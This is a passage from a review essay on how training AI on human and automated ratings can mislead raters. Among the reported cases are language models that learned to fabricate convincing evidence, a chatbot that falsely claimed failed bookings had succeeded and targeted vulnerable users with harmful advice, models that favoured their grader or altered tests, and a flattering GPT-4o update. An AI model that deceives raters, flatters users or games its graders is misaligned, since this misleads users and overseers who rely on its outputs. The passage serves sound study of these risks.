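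Ban and colleagues found a drift in the opposite direction. They examined 205 images from their best early version of FLUX.2 that had lost to images from the original generator. Some looked like cinematic photographs although the prompt had specified another style, such as that of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow. Others contained garbled text, such as writing on a napkin in a picture that should have had none.

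Drifts towards both anime and photorealism suggest that each reward model learned something particular to its own data, because a bias in human vision should produce similar habits in generators trained on different sets of human votes. However, the raters and requests also differed. Strong colour and added ornament are better candidates for a shared human taste, because something like them appears in more than one experiment. All of these experiments used still images, so they provide no evidence about motion in generated video.

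Researchers often define reward hacking in a way that excludes cases where raters are fooled. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), for example, uses the term for a score that rises while people judge the images to be worse. A perceptual exploit would raise both the score and people's ratings, so anyone who looks only for disagreement between them will miss it.

The versions of FLUX.2 that Ban and colleagues put to a public vote had also received rewards for following the request, and the strongest of them included training in which detectors looked for garbled text and unwanted photorealism. Its rating on Arena rose from about 1133 to 1202. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of 69 points corresponds to winning

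$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-69/400}} \approx 60\%$$

of direct comparisons. People therefore preferred the corrected generator. With a second generator, Ideogram-4, an AI judge chose the version trained on preference alone over the original only 27% of the time.

How the detectors were used in training also mattered, since rewarding a generator for satisfying a detector gives it another score to exploit. When the researchers rewarded FLUX.2 for passing the detectors, an AI judge preferred its images to the original model's in 53% of comparisons. When a detected fault instead cancelled the image's preference reward, the figure was 63%.

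People may share reward models' bias toward attractive faces. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) discusses an experiment in which participants briefly saw real faces and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. The more attractive a face was, the more real they thought it was. Attractive faces could win votes for generated images in the same way, although raters usually know these images are artificial and can look at them for as long as they like.

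A model can also learn a habit from the instructions that raters receive. In the rating guidelines of *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), fidelity and beauty matter more for most tasks than how well an image matches the text. If a generator learns from such ratings to neglect the request, the fault lies in the guidelines, which the raters followed, and the generator hasn't exploited anyone's perception.

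### Answers and programs judged against the clock

Experiments on text have measured human error directly, which the image studies mostly did not. Wen and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter language models and had people judge their outputs before and after training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle.

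The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from about 8,500 judgements of answers and arguments, and the other from about 39,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare chatbots' replies. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each puzzle, because people checking programs in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

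Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on inputs they chose. The researchers had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, but dropped those who did badly or cheated in a practice round. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts. Each group judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing which version of the model had produced them.

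| Task and training score | Rise in approval, points | Raters' errors, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct) rose after training. The researchers calculated this rate only from questions that both versions of the model had got wrong, so better explanations of correct answers can't account for the increase. When the model had been trained with the task-specific reward model, raters made more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin.

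Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the task, made more errors with the trained model than with the original, so the effect didn't come from a few gullible people. Raters also used the full three minutes for answers from both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so the effect didn't come from laziness either.

In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model could begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, it argued consistently for its choice and picked quotations that seemed to support it. Raters perceived these texts correctly but believed them, often because they didn't have time to check them. This is misleading argument combined with missing information,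 not a perceptual exploit.

The programming result depended mainly on weak checks by raters. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, whereas wrong programs from the trained model could pass every test the rater wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the original model's program, but it passed every test the rater tried.

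The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled branches, so raters relied on tests instead of following the logic. This is the closest the experiment comes to exploiting perception, because a fault can be easier to see in tidy code. The researchers did not show raters clearer versions of the same programs, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of poor readability from other reasons raters missed faults.

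The researchers also trained both models on true correctness and had people judge outputs for 160 of the questions. The models became more accurate, while approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased far less than in the main experiment. The models had therefore learned to convince people because of the scores used in the main experiment, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

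### The missing story

How those scores came to teach persuasion is now in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) originally wanted to build on the experiment, but found serious problems when they read its code. They describe these in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could assess whether the argument sounded plausible but could not check it against the text. The model in training received only the beginning of each story, cut to fewer than 500 tokens from an average of about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it classified 86% to 88% of the cut stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

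Under these conditions, a model can raise its score only by improving its argument, because it usually has to guess the answer and the reward model can't recognise a correct guess. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models each favoured one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. The original starting model already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

They then corrected the set-up for the Chatbot Arena reward model by giving the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. During training, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward model's score rose too.

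Because the researchers had changed several things at once, they also tested the newer model and the reasoning step with the stories cut or withheld as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But accuracy did not fall as the score rose, whereas it had fallen in their repetition of the original experiment. That decline must have depended partly on the older model or how they prompted it.

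The programming task had a milder version of the problem. About a third of the puzzle descriptions were cut off, and the model's programs were limited to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense code, which would explain why the programs became harder to read without any pressure to fool people. They did not retrain the programming model to test this.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers say they limited the information deliberately to make the design realistic, because people who rate outputs also work with limited information. The first author pointed to earlier experiments in which human judges had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the paper never mentions the choice to limit information.

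The defence describes a real situation, since some developers train on ratings from people who can't check the sources. But it also narrows the finding, because Wen and colleagues had presented their result as a consequence of ordinary training, and a developer who wanted correct answers would normally give both models the necessary text.

The critique includes no new study of raters, so it does not change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. Arguments optimised only against the reward model, which did not have the passage, also persuaded people who could have checked them against it. This is good evidence of transfer from a reward model to human raters, even if the training conditions were unusual.

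Nor does higher accuracy show that the corrected training made wrong answers less convincing. A model that is right 72% of the time could still argue very persuasively in the other 28% of cases. If $a$ is the model's accuracy and $f$ the raters' false positive rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong but approved is

$$(1-a)\,f$$

Wrong answers that raters approve make up 35% of all answers at the 50% accuracy and 70% false positive rate that Wen and colleagues measured. At 72% accuracy and the same false positive rate, they would make up 20%, less than the 23% for a model with 50% accuracy and the original false positive rate of 47%. Better accuracy could reduce the harm even if raters were just as easy to fool, but only a new human study could establish how easy they would be to fool.

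Chandna and colleagues retrained a model in only one of the three set-ups, and they lacked the computing power to separate the effect of the newer model from that of the reasoning step. The task-specific reward model also lacked the story, so that result has the same weakness. The programming result is less affected, because most of the puzzle descriptions were complete and the reward came from running the programs. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment can show how often ordinary training with paid raters leads models to do so.

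### Learning from users instead of paid raters

Carroll had earlier studied a different source of approval, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with safety training, over repeated rounds. In each round, it talked to users simulated by other language models, and the researchers then trained it on the conversations that had received especially good or bad feedback.

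In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. The user tended to give poor feedback if the chatbot admitted the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In other settings it learned to encourage drug use or theft by users who wanted encouragement, to leave out the drawbacks of a risky choice, and to agree with extreme political opinions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Versions of Gemma 2, a different family of models, also learned to behave harmfully, including one with 27 billion parameters.

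The researchers then made only some of the simulated therapy users vulnerable. Even when these were 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave them harmful advice while treating almost everyone else properly. A simple calculation explains why. Suppose that a manipulative reply gains $g$ points of approval from a vulnerable user and loses $l$ points from anyone else, and that a share $q$ of users is vulnerable. The average gain is

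$$\text{manipulating everyone: } qg - (1-q)\,l, \qquad \text{manipulating only the vulnerable: } qg$$

If $q$ is 2% and both $g$ and $l$ are 1, manipulating everyone loses 0.96 points per user, while targeting gains 0.02. The gain from targeting is positive however rare the vulnerable users are.

Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its output. It can't target anyone, so a trick pays only if it works on average, which requires

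$$q > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

If gains and losses are equal, more than half of the raters would have to be vulnerable. Williams and colleagues note an exception for raters who hold the conversation themselves, because they reveal something about their character as they type. Users may also want different things than raters do. A user who hopes for support will approve of it, whereas a paid rater has instructions to follow and no personal stake in the advice.

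The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Making standard safety examples up to 75% of the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but it learned to talk users out of the booking instead, which was harder for the filter to detect. Standard tests for excessive agreement and toxic language often showed no change.

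These tricks did not exploit perception. The booking user lacked information, and the user who wanted encouragement received it. The researchers also built in the weaknesses by instructing the simulated users to reward certain bad replies. The experiment therefore tests whether a model learns to exploit such a weakness and which users it targets, not how common the weakness is. No real users took part, though Chandna and colleagues say that deployed systems trained on user feedback have already misled people.

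### Models that act on beliefs about their grader

Blind selection could explain the tricks in all of these experiments. Højmark and colleagues, whose promise-breaking test appeared earlier, tried to measure how much a model's beliefs about its judge guide its behaviour. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives an example. A late version of o3 was asked for a random odd number, next to stray text describing a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

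A chosen example like this can't show how general the behaviour is, and a model that reads about a grader in its instructions may suspect a test. The researchers therefore used invented documents, as in the promise-breaking test. They also needed to separate pleasing the grader from pleasing the user, because a model that learns what the grader likes might assume that users like it too. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and another party preferred the opposite. In the second copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. If $R$ is how often a copy uses the first style, the measure is

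$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader prefers it}) - R(\text{grader prefers the opposite})$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The styles were harmless matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, and the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between early and late versions of o3. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, so the late model had become more responsive to the grader in particular.

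The researchers converted rates to log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, for most comparisons, because a rate near 0% or 100% can't get much closer to that limit. On this scale, the promise-breaking rates reported earlier differ by about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The gap was also much larger for the late version in a second honesty test, where the model could falsify figures in a report to regulators.

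Models that had learned to cheat showed the same tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks until they altered the tests instead of solving the problems. The average gap on one style of code was 86 percentage points in the model based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. In the model based on Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that specific behaviour.

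The graders in these experiments were automated, and the documents stated outright what the graders preferred, so the results don't involve perception or argument. They are evidence that training can make a model more likely to serve its grader at the expense of its users or developers. The evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The increase was clear on brief Python problems and on the promise test, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises and on tasks that included a moral dilemma. The researchers don't know why the results were mixed, though they suspect that the models recalled the invented documents less often in those settings.

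## Evidence from deployed chatbots and public rating sites

People also rate AI outputs outside experiments, by voting on comparison sites and pressing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chatbots. These ratings come from real users with their own questions, and there are enough of them to reveal biases that a laboratory study would be too small to detect. But they rarely come with an independent measure of quality. For example, when a visitor asks for advice on a job offer and votes for one of two replies, nobody checks which reply was better.

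The voters also choose to take part, and little is known about how they judge the answers. On Showdown, Scale AI's comparison site, about 89% of users had a college degree and about 60% had made three or fewer comparisons, according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on a French government site of the same name, warns that some visitors may not read both answers carefully and may rely on length, tone or formatting.

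### How sites adjust for length and formatting

In August 2024, Arena still went by the name Chatbot Arena. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site began to estimate the effect of presentation on its votes. The ordinary ranking uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as reward models, with a strength $\beta$ for each model instead of a score for each output. LMSYS added a term for each of four features, which were length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages:

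$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

Each $z$ describes how much the two answers differ in one feature, and each $\gamma$ is the weight of that feature. For length, the calculation starts from

$$\frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. A gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then rescaled the result so that one unit is one standard deviation.

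A computer fits all the strengths and weights to the votes at the same time. It can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because the same models meet on many questions, and the gap in length between their answers varies from question to question. The adjusted ranking orders the models by strength ($\beta$) alone.

The weight for length was 0.249, while no formatting weight exceeded 0.031. An answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one would therefore win about 56% of votes. Suppose a terse model wins 45% of its comparisons with a wordy one, whose answers are always longer by that amount. The terse model's raw lead in log-odds is $\ln(0.45/0.55) \approx -0.20$. Removing the length effect of −0.25 leaves an adjusted lead of +0.05, which puts the terse model slightly ahead.

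Similar adjustments have changed rankings on three sites:

| Site and date | Model | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| | Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| Showdown, September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
| | GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 |
| Compar:IA, July 2026 | Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| | GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |

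According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the adjusted ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025.

On Showdown, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. OpenAI's o3, which often sent plain text, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale AI adjusted for formatting alone. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more thorough work. If so, this would be a bias in perception, since waiting doesn't improve the text. But slower answers may also be better in ways the adjustment missed, and Scale AI didn't test the effect by adding delays.

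Position on the screen is a simpler case, because it doesn't affect an answer's quality. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported a bias towards the left-hand answer in a new kind of comparison that interrupts an ordinary chat. Arena now corrects for this bias. A model can't exploit it, because it doesn't choose where its answer appears.

### Removing bias or removing quality

The latest detailed figures come from *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA. The study reconstructed the text each voter had seen, excluding anything the models wrote after the vote. Its full analysis covered 116 models and 127,092 votes, and adjusted for formatting, length, vocabulary, readability and sentence structure.

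An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% better odds of winning, enough to turn an even match into about 53% to 47%. The figure for length was 8%. The largest reliable effect, 17%, was for variety of vocabulary, measured by counting the different words in each stretch of 50. These effects on single votes are small, but the models' scores are close together, so the adjustment moved 36 models by at least ten places.

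Bold text improved an answer's odds of winning a vote by 16% when people voted after a single question, but by only 3% when they voted after a longer conversation. The effect of varied vocabulary hardly changed, at 16% and 14%. Readers can see bold text at a glance but notice varied vocabulary only by reading, so these results fit the idea that bold text wins votes through a quick first impression, which should matter less to people who spend longer with the answers. However, users choose whether to continue a conversation, and those who do may differ in other ways.

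Bold text can also be useful, because it helps a reader find the main point. In an exploratory breakdown by task, its effect was large for advice and summaries but absent for translations, which seldom need emphasis. Longer answers may contain more of what the user needs. LMSYS gives the example of a worked explanation, which can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and more accurate. In such cases, adjusting for length also removes some of the credit for a better answer.

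Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether the adjusted rankings agreed better than the raw ranking with benchmarks that don't depend on votes. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting also slightly lowered the correlation with six other benchmarks, although none of these differences was statistically reliable. The benchmarks don't measure every aspect of answer quality, and the index did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, the models that moved furthest on the live site. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that the adjustment brings a ranking closer to true quality.

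Tone raises the same problem. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reported that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. The site's example of a very negative answer was a blunt but correct reply to a nonsensical question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. Voters may have preferred negative answers like this one because they were correct.

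Arena has since added a ranking of AI agents based on what users do, such as downloading a file or asking the agent to try again. This avoids some of the biases of voting, but people also download files that only look finished.

### The Llama 4 dispute

Developers can tune a model to win votes, and one such case became public in April 2025. When Meta released its Llama 4 models, it reported that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena. The public could not download that version. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". A Meta spokesperson, quoted in the AI Incident Database, called it a "chat optimized version we experimented with" and said the company tries many custom variants. According to the same report, Meta had not explicitly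 broken LMArena's rules.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, the experimental model consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then added the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

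The gap between the two versions is good evidence that a developer can tune a model to win more public votes. It can't show which features won those votes, because the versions differed in several ways. The experimental version fell in the ranking when LMArena adjusted for tone and emoji as well as length and formatting, but the emoji probably contributed little, since their estimated weight was close to zero. It is also unclear how many voters made a mistake, since some may have enjoyed a chattier model.

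As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a developer that wants a score for a model before its release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Developers may still test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels, and Arena shares the results with them privately. In an earlier reply to critics, Arena said any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for.

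Testing many variants and releasing the most popular one is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, with the public as the rater. Some of the winner's lead will be luck, so Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the release. The new votes correct for luck, but they don't correct for a bias that most voters share.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

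OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A moderate change in the weight given to user ratings can determine whether training encourages or discourages flattery. Suppose a flattering reply loses 2 points on the main signal and gains 3 on user ratings. If user ratings have a 30% weight in the total reward, flattery lowers the total by 0.5 points, so training discourages it. If they have a 50% weight, flattery raises the total by 0.5 points. OpenAI's account was an early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect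 of user ratings.

Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests required for a release measured flattery. A small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, though some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and give more weight to testers' impressions. It committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if user tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release.

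Flattery works through a social effect. People approve of praise because they like to hear it or because they trust the model's opinion. A user who reads that a poor business plan is brilliant has perceived the words correctly, and plainer type or a longer look would not change what they read.

The case is still relevant to perceptual exploits because OpenAI trained the model partly on user approval and then tested it by measuring user approval again, so a trait that users liked counted in its favour both times. A perceptual exploit would pass such a test in the same way. It might also last longer after release, because people can recognise flattery and complain about it but may not notice that an image or a voice has swayed them.

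### Images, video and voice

Perception should matter most when people judge images, video and voices, but there is less evidence from public votes on these. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* reports an experiment that imitates part of what an image rating site does. Forty-seven people ranked sets of four portraits that they believed were all AI-generated. Two portraits in each set were real photographs, and the main analysis compared only those two.

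Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference, but favouring attractive faces is a legitimate answer to that question. When they were asked about quality, the effect looks like a perceptual bias, since an attractive face doesn't make a photograph more faithful. However, the participants had rated attractiveness from the same photographs, so better lighting or focus could have raised both judgements.

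The researchers then used these rankings to simulate a leaderboard. Attractive AI-generated faces beat less attractive real ones by about 124 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. The researchers had chosen faces that differed greatly in attractiveness, with average ratings of 68 and 34 out of 100, so the gap between rival generators on a real site would probably be much smaller.

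Reward models trained on human choices show a similar preference. The researchers edited 40 features of faces one at a time, and attractiveness had the strongest link to the score in four of the five models they tested. They also prompted the image generator PixArt-α with "a photo of an unattractive face" and searched for versions that one of these reward models scored highly. Despite the prompt, the average attractiveness of the faces, as estimated by another network, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

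This is a plausible way for a generator to come to exploit a human bias, but every step took place in a laboratory. Nobody appears to have documented a clear perceptual exploit in a deployed image, video or voice system. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that none exist, because votes alone can't distinguish an exploit from a better output. A rating site can count bold passages and adjust for them, but it is harder to measure how glossy a picture is or how trustworthy a voice sounds.

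## Experiments on raters and on ways to protect their judgement

Controlled experiments can reveal errors that don't show up in public votes, because the researchers either decide what raters see or know the right answers in advance. Two recent experiments found that people can be poor at monitoring their own judgements, which weakens some obvious safeguards.

### Swapped choices that raters don't notice

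In a psychology experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the pictures. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps and gave detailed reasons for choices they had never made. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether it also occurs when people rate AI text.

Wu recruited 50 people online. Each read 20 requests, saw two AI responses to each, and picked the better one. After half of the choices, a new page displayed the chosen response and asked for a written reason. Four of these pages instead displayed the rejected response, under a heading that called it the participant's selection. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

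The 91% of swaps counted as undetected probably include some that people noticed. Language models sorted the written reasons and counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly mentioned it. In about a third of all swap trials, the written reason fitted the response the person had originally chosen. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. The page also hid the other response, so participants had to rely on memory to notice a swap.

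The 91% figure also isn't an error rate for ratings, because the participants had already made their choices, and developers train on those choices. But the result does cast doubt on written reasons as a check, because in 42 of the swap trials people justified the response they had rejected by citing its content. Wu also cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people favoured the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings over the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position. Similarly, a rater swayed by a glossy picture could sincerely say they chose it for its accuracy.

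Wu then tested how unreliable labels affect reward models by swapping some of the labels in a standard set of human preferences. Swapping 10% of them lowered the accuracy of the smaller of two reward models by only 0.9 percentage points, which a routine check could easily miss. Swapping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs changed which option that model scored higher in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when the clearest 30% were swapped. Slight perceptual biases should mostly affect close pairs, so they may do more damage than their size suggests.

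### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Researching an answer may not help a rater who already expects it to be right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants stated their initial confidence, read GPT-4's answer, and stated their confidence again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final verdict. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

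After their research, participants had become more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Half of the participants had also received research questions that GPT-4 suggested for checking its answer, but these didn't help. In that group, 73% of final answers were correct, compared with 74% in the other group. Experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

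Finding no contradiction is a fair reason for some extra confidence. But if people judge correctly how informative their searches are, their confidence in wrong answers should fall on average. With $e$ as whatever the search turns up, and confidence measured in log-odds, the average change is

$$E\left[\ln\frac{P(e \mid \text{right})}{P(e \mid \text{wrong})}\right] \le 0 \quad \text{when the answer is wrong}$$

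Suppose people believe that a search will find a problem with 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, when it really finds one with only 20% of wrong answers. Their log-odds that an answer is right rise by 1.56 each time they find nothing and fall by 2.77 each time they find a problem. Over many wrong answers, their log-odds rise by an average of 0.69. Participants may have overestimated how well their searches detect errors in this way, though GPT-4 got only 12 questions wrong, so the result depends on a small set.

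A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports on ten more people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the others, but their scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 for people who had seen only GPT-4's answer. Two of the ten did better than all 106 main participants. The group is small, but the difference in spread suggests that seeing the same AI answer leads people to make the same mistakes.

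### Why more raters don't remove a shared bias

Developers often combine several raters' verdicts by majority vote. Suppose each of $n$ raters has a probability $p$ of making the same error about an output, and their individual slips are independent. For an odd number of raters, the majority errs with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

| Chance that each rater errs | Majority of 5 errs | Majority of 101 errs |
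|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 2% |
| 52% | 54% | 66% |
| 60% | 68% | 98% |

These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not measured error rates. Extra raters help with outputs that most people judge correctly, but they make an error more likely when an output misleads most people.

Averaging scores has a similar limit. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) separates each judge's error into a part that all judges share, a part that varies between judges, and random noise. Averaging leaves the shared part untouched. If the varying parts have a correlation of $\rho$, then $k$ judges reduce them only as much as this number of independent judges would:

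$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth about ten independent ones, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much AI judges' errors overlap. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

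Kohli estimates that human judges are about twice as independent, but took the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer. If most people share a mistake, it counts as correct, so the estimate can't reveal the kind of bias that a perceptual exploit would use.

### Changing what raters see

Giving raters more time should help when a fault is visible but easy to miss. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, ran a public website where 50,444 people judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated. After the first five pictures, the site chose each viewing time at random, from one second to unlimited. People recognised 80% of AI-generated images when they had ten seconds and only 82% when they had 20.

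Longer viewing also did not remove the extra errors caused by perturbed pictures of cats and dogs, and 20 minutes of research made people surer of wrong answers. Tripling the time per rating also roughly triples the wage bill, and Recchia and colleagues' participants earned $17.50 per question. A cheaper approach is to have raters examine a random sample of outputs for much longer, and to extend the time for all outputs only if the verdicts change.

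A second viewpoint provides information that a rater cannot get by looking longer at the first. Most of the recent tests of this involve AI judges of robots. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that had to put a cube in a tray. In some failures, the arm still held the cube in the air. A low camera in front of the tray showed the gap under the cube if the cube was above the rim, but the rim could hide the gap if the cube was lower. From this camera's view, an AI judge accepted none of 160 high cubes as successes, but accepted 148 of 160 low ones.

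Other cameras led to different errors. Judges more often accepted a cube held in the air when they saw it from an oblique angle, and a cube lying behind its goal when they saw it from the low front camera. Combining views should therefore work better than looking for one ideal camera. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), five AI judges built to use several cameras scored 0.05 to 0.10 higher with extra views, on a 0-to-1 accuracy scale. For four of them, part of the gain arose because the single-view test repeated one image in slots meant for different cameras.

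The evidence on human raters comes from a simulated robot hand that seemed to grasp an object. It stopped fooling raters once they could judge depth. Extra cameras are easy to add in a simulation and not much harder to add on a real robot, but they don't help with a generated picture, because there is no scene to photograph from another side.

Varying the presentation can be used more widely. A team can show the same answer with and without bold text, or the same picture with different lighting, and assign the versions to raters at random. Since the substance is the same, a difference in approval measures the effect of presentation. Making the presentation of both options more alike, as in the normalisation experiment on photographs, can then reduce the bias. The drawback is that presentation is sometimes part of what makes an answer or picture good.

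Small effects also take many ratings to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% approval, a team needs about 390 ratings of each version. For a difference between 50% and 52%, it needs about 9,800.

Raters can also receive different information, so that a single trick is unlikely to fool all of them. One might see the finished product, another might see the record of how the system made it, and a third might judge the product without reading the system's claims about it. Majority voting works well when people are right more often than chance and their errors are not strongly correlated. But *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) warns that people often rely on similar information even when they decide separately.

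Requiring two raters to approve an output screens out more wrong outputs, but it also rejects more correct ones. If each rater accepts 40% of wrong outputs and 90% of correct ones, and their errors are independent, requiring both to approve lowers the false positive rate to 16% and the share of correct outputs accepted to 81%. If the same feature fools both raters, the false positive rate stays close to 40%, even though the developer has paid for two ratings.

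### Checking against known answers

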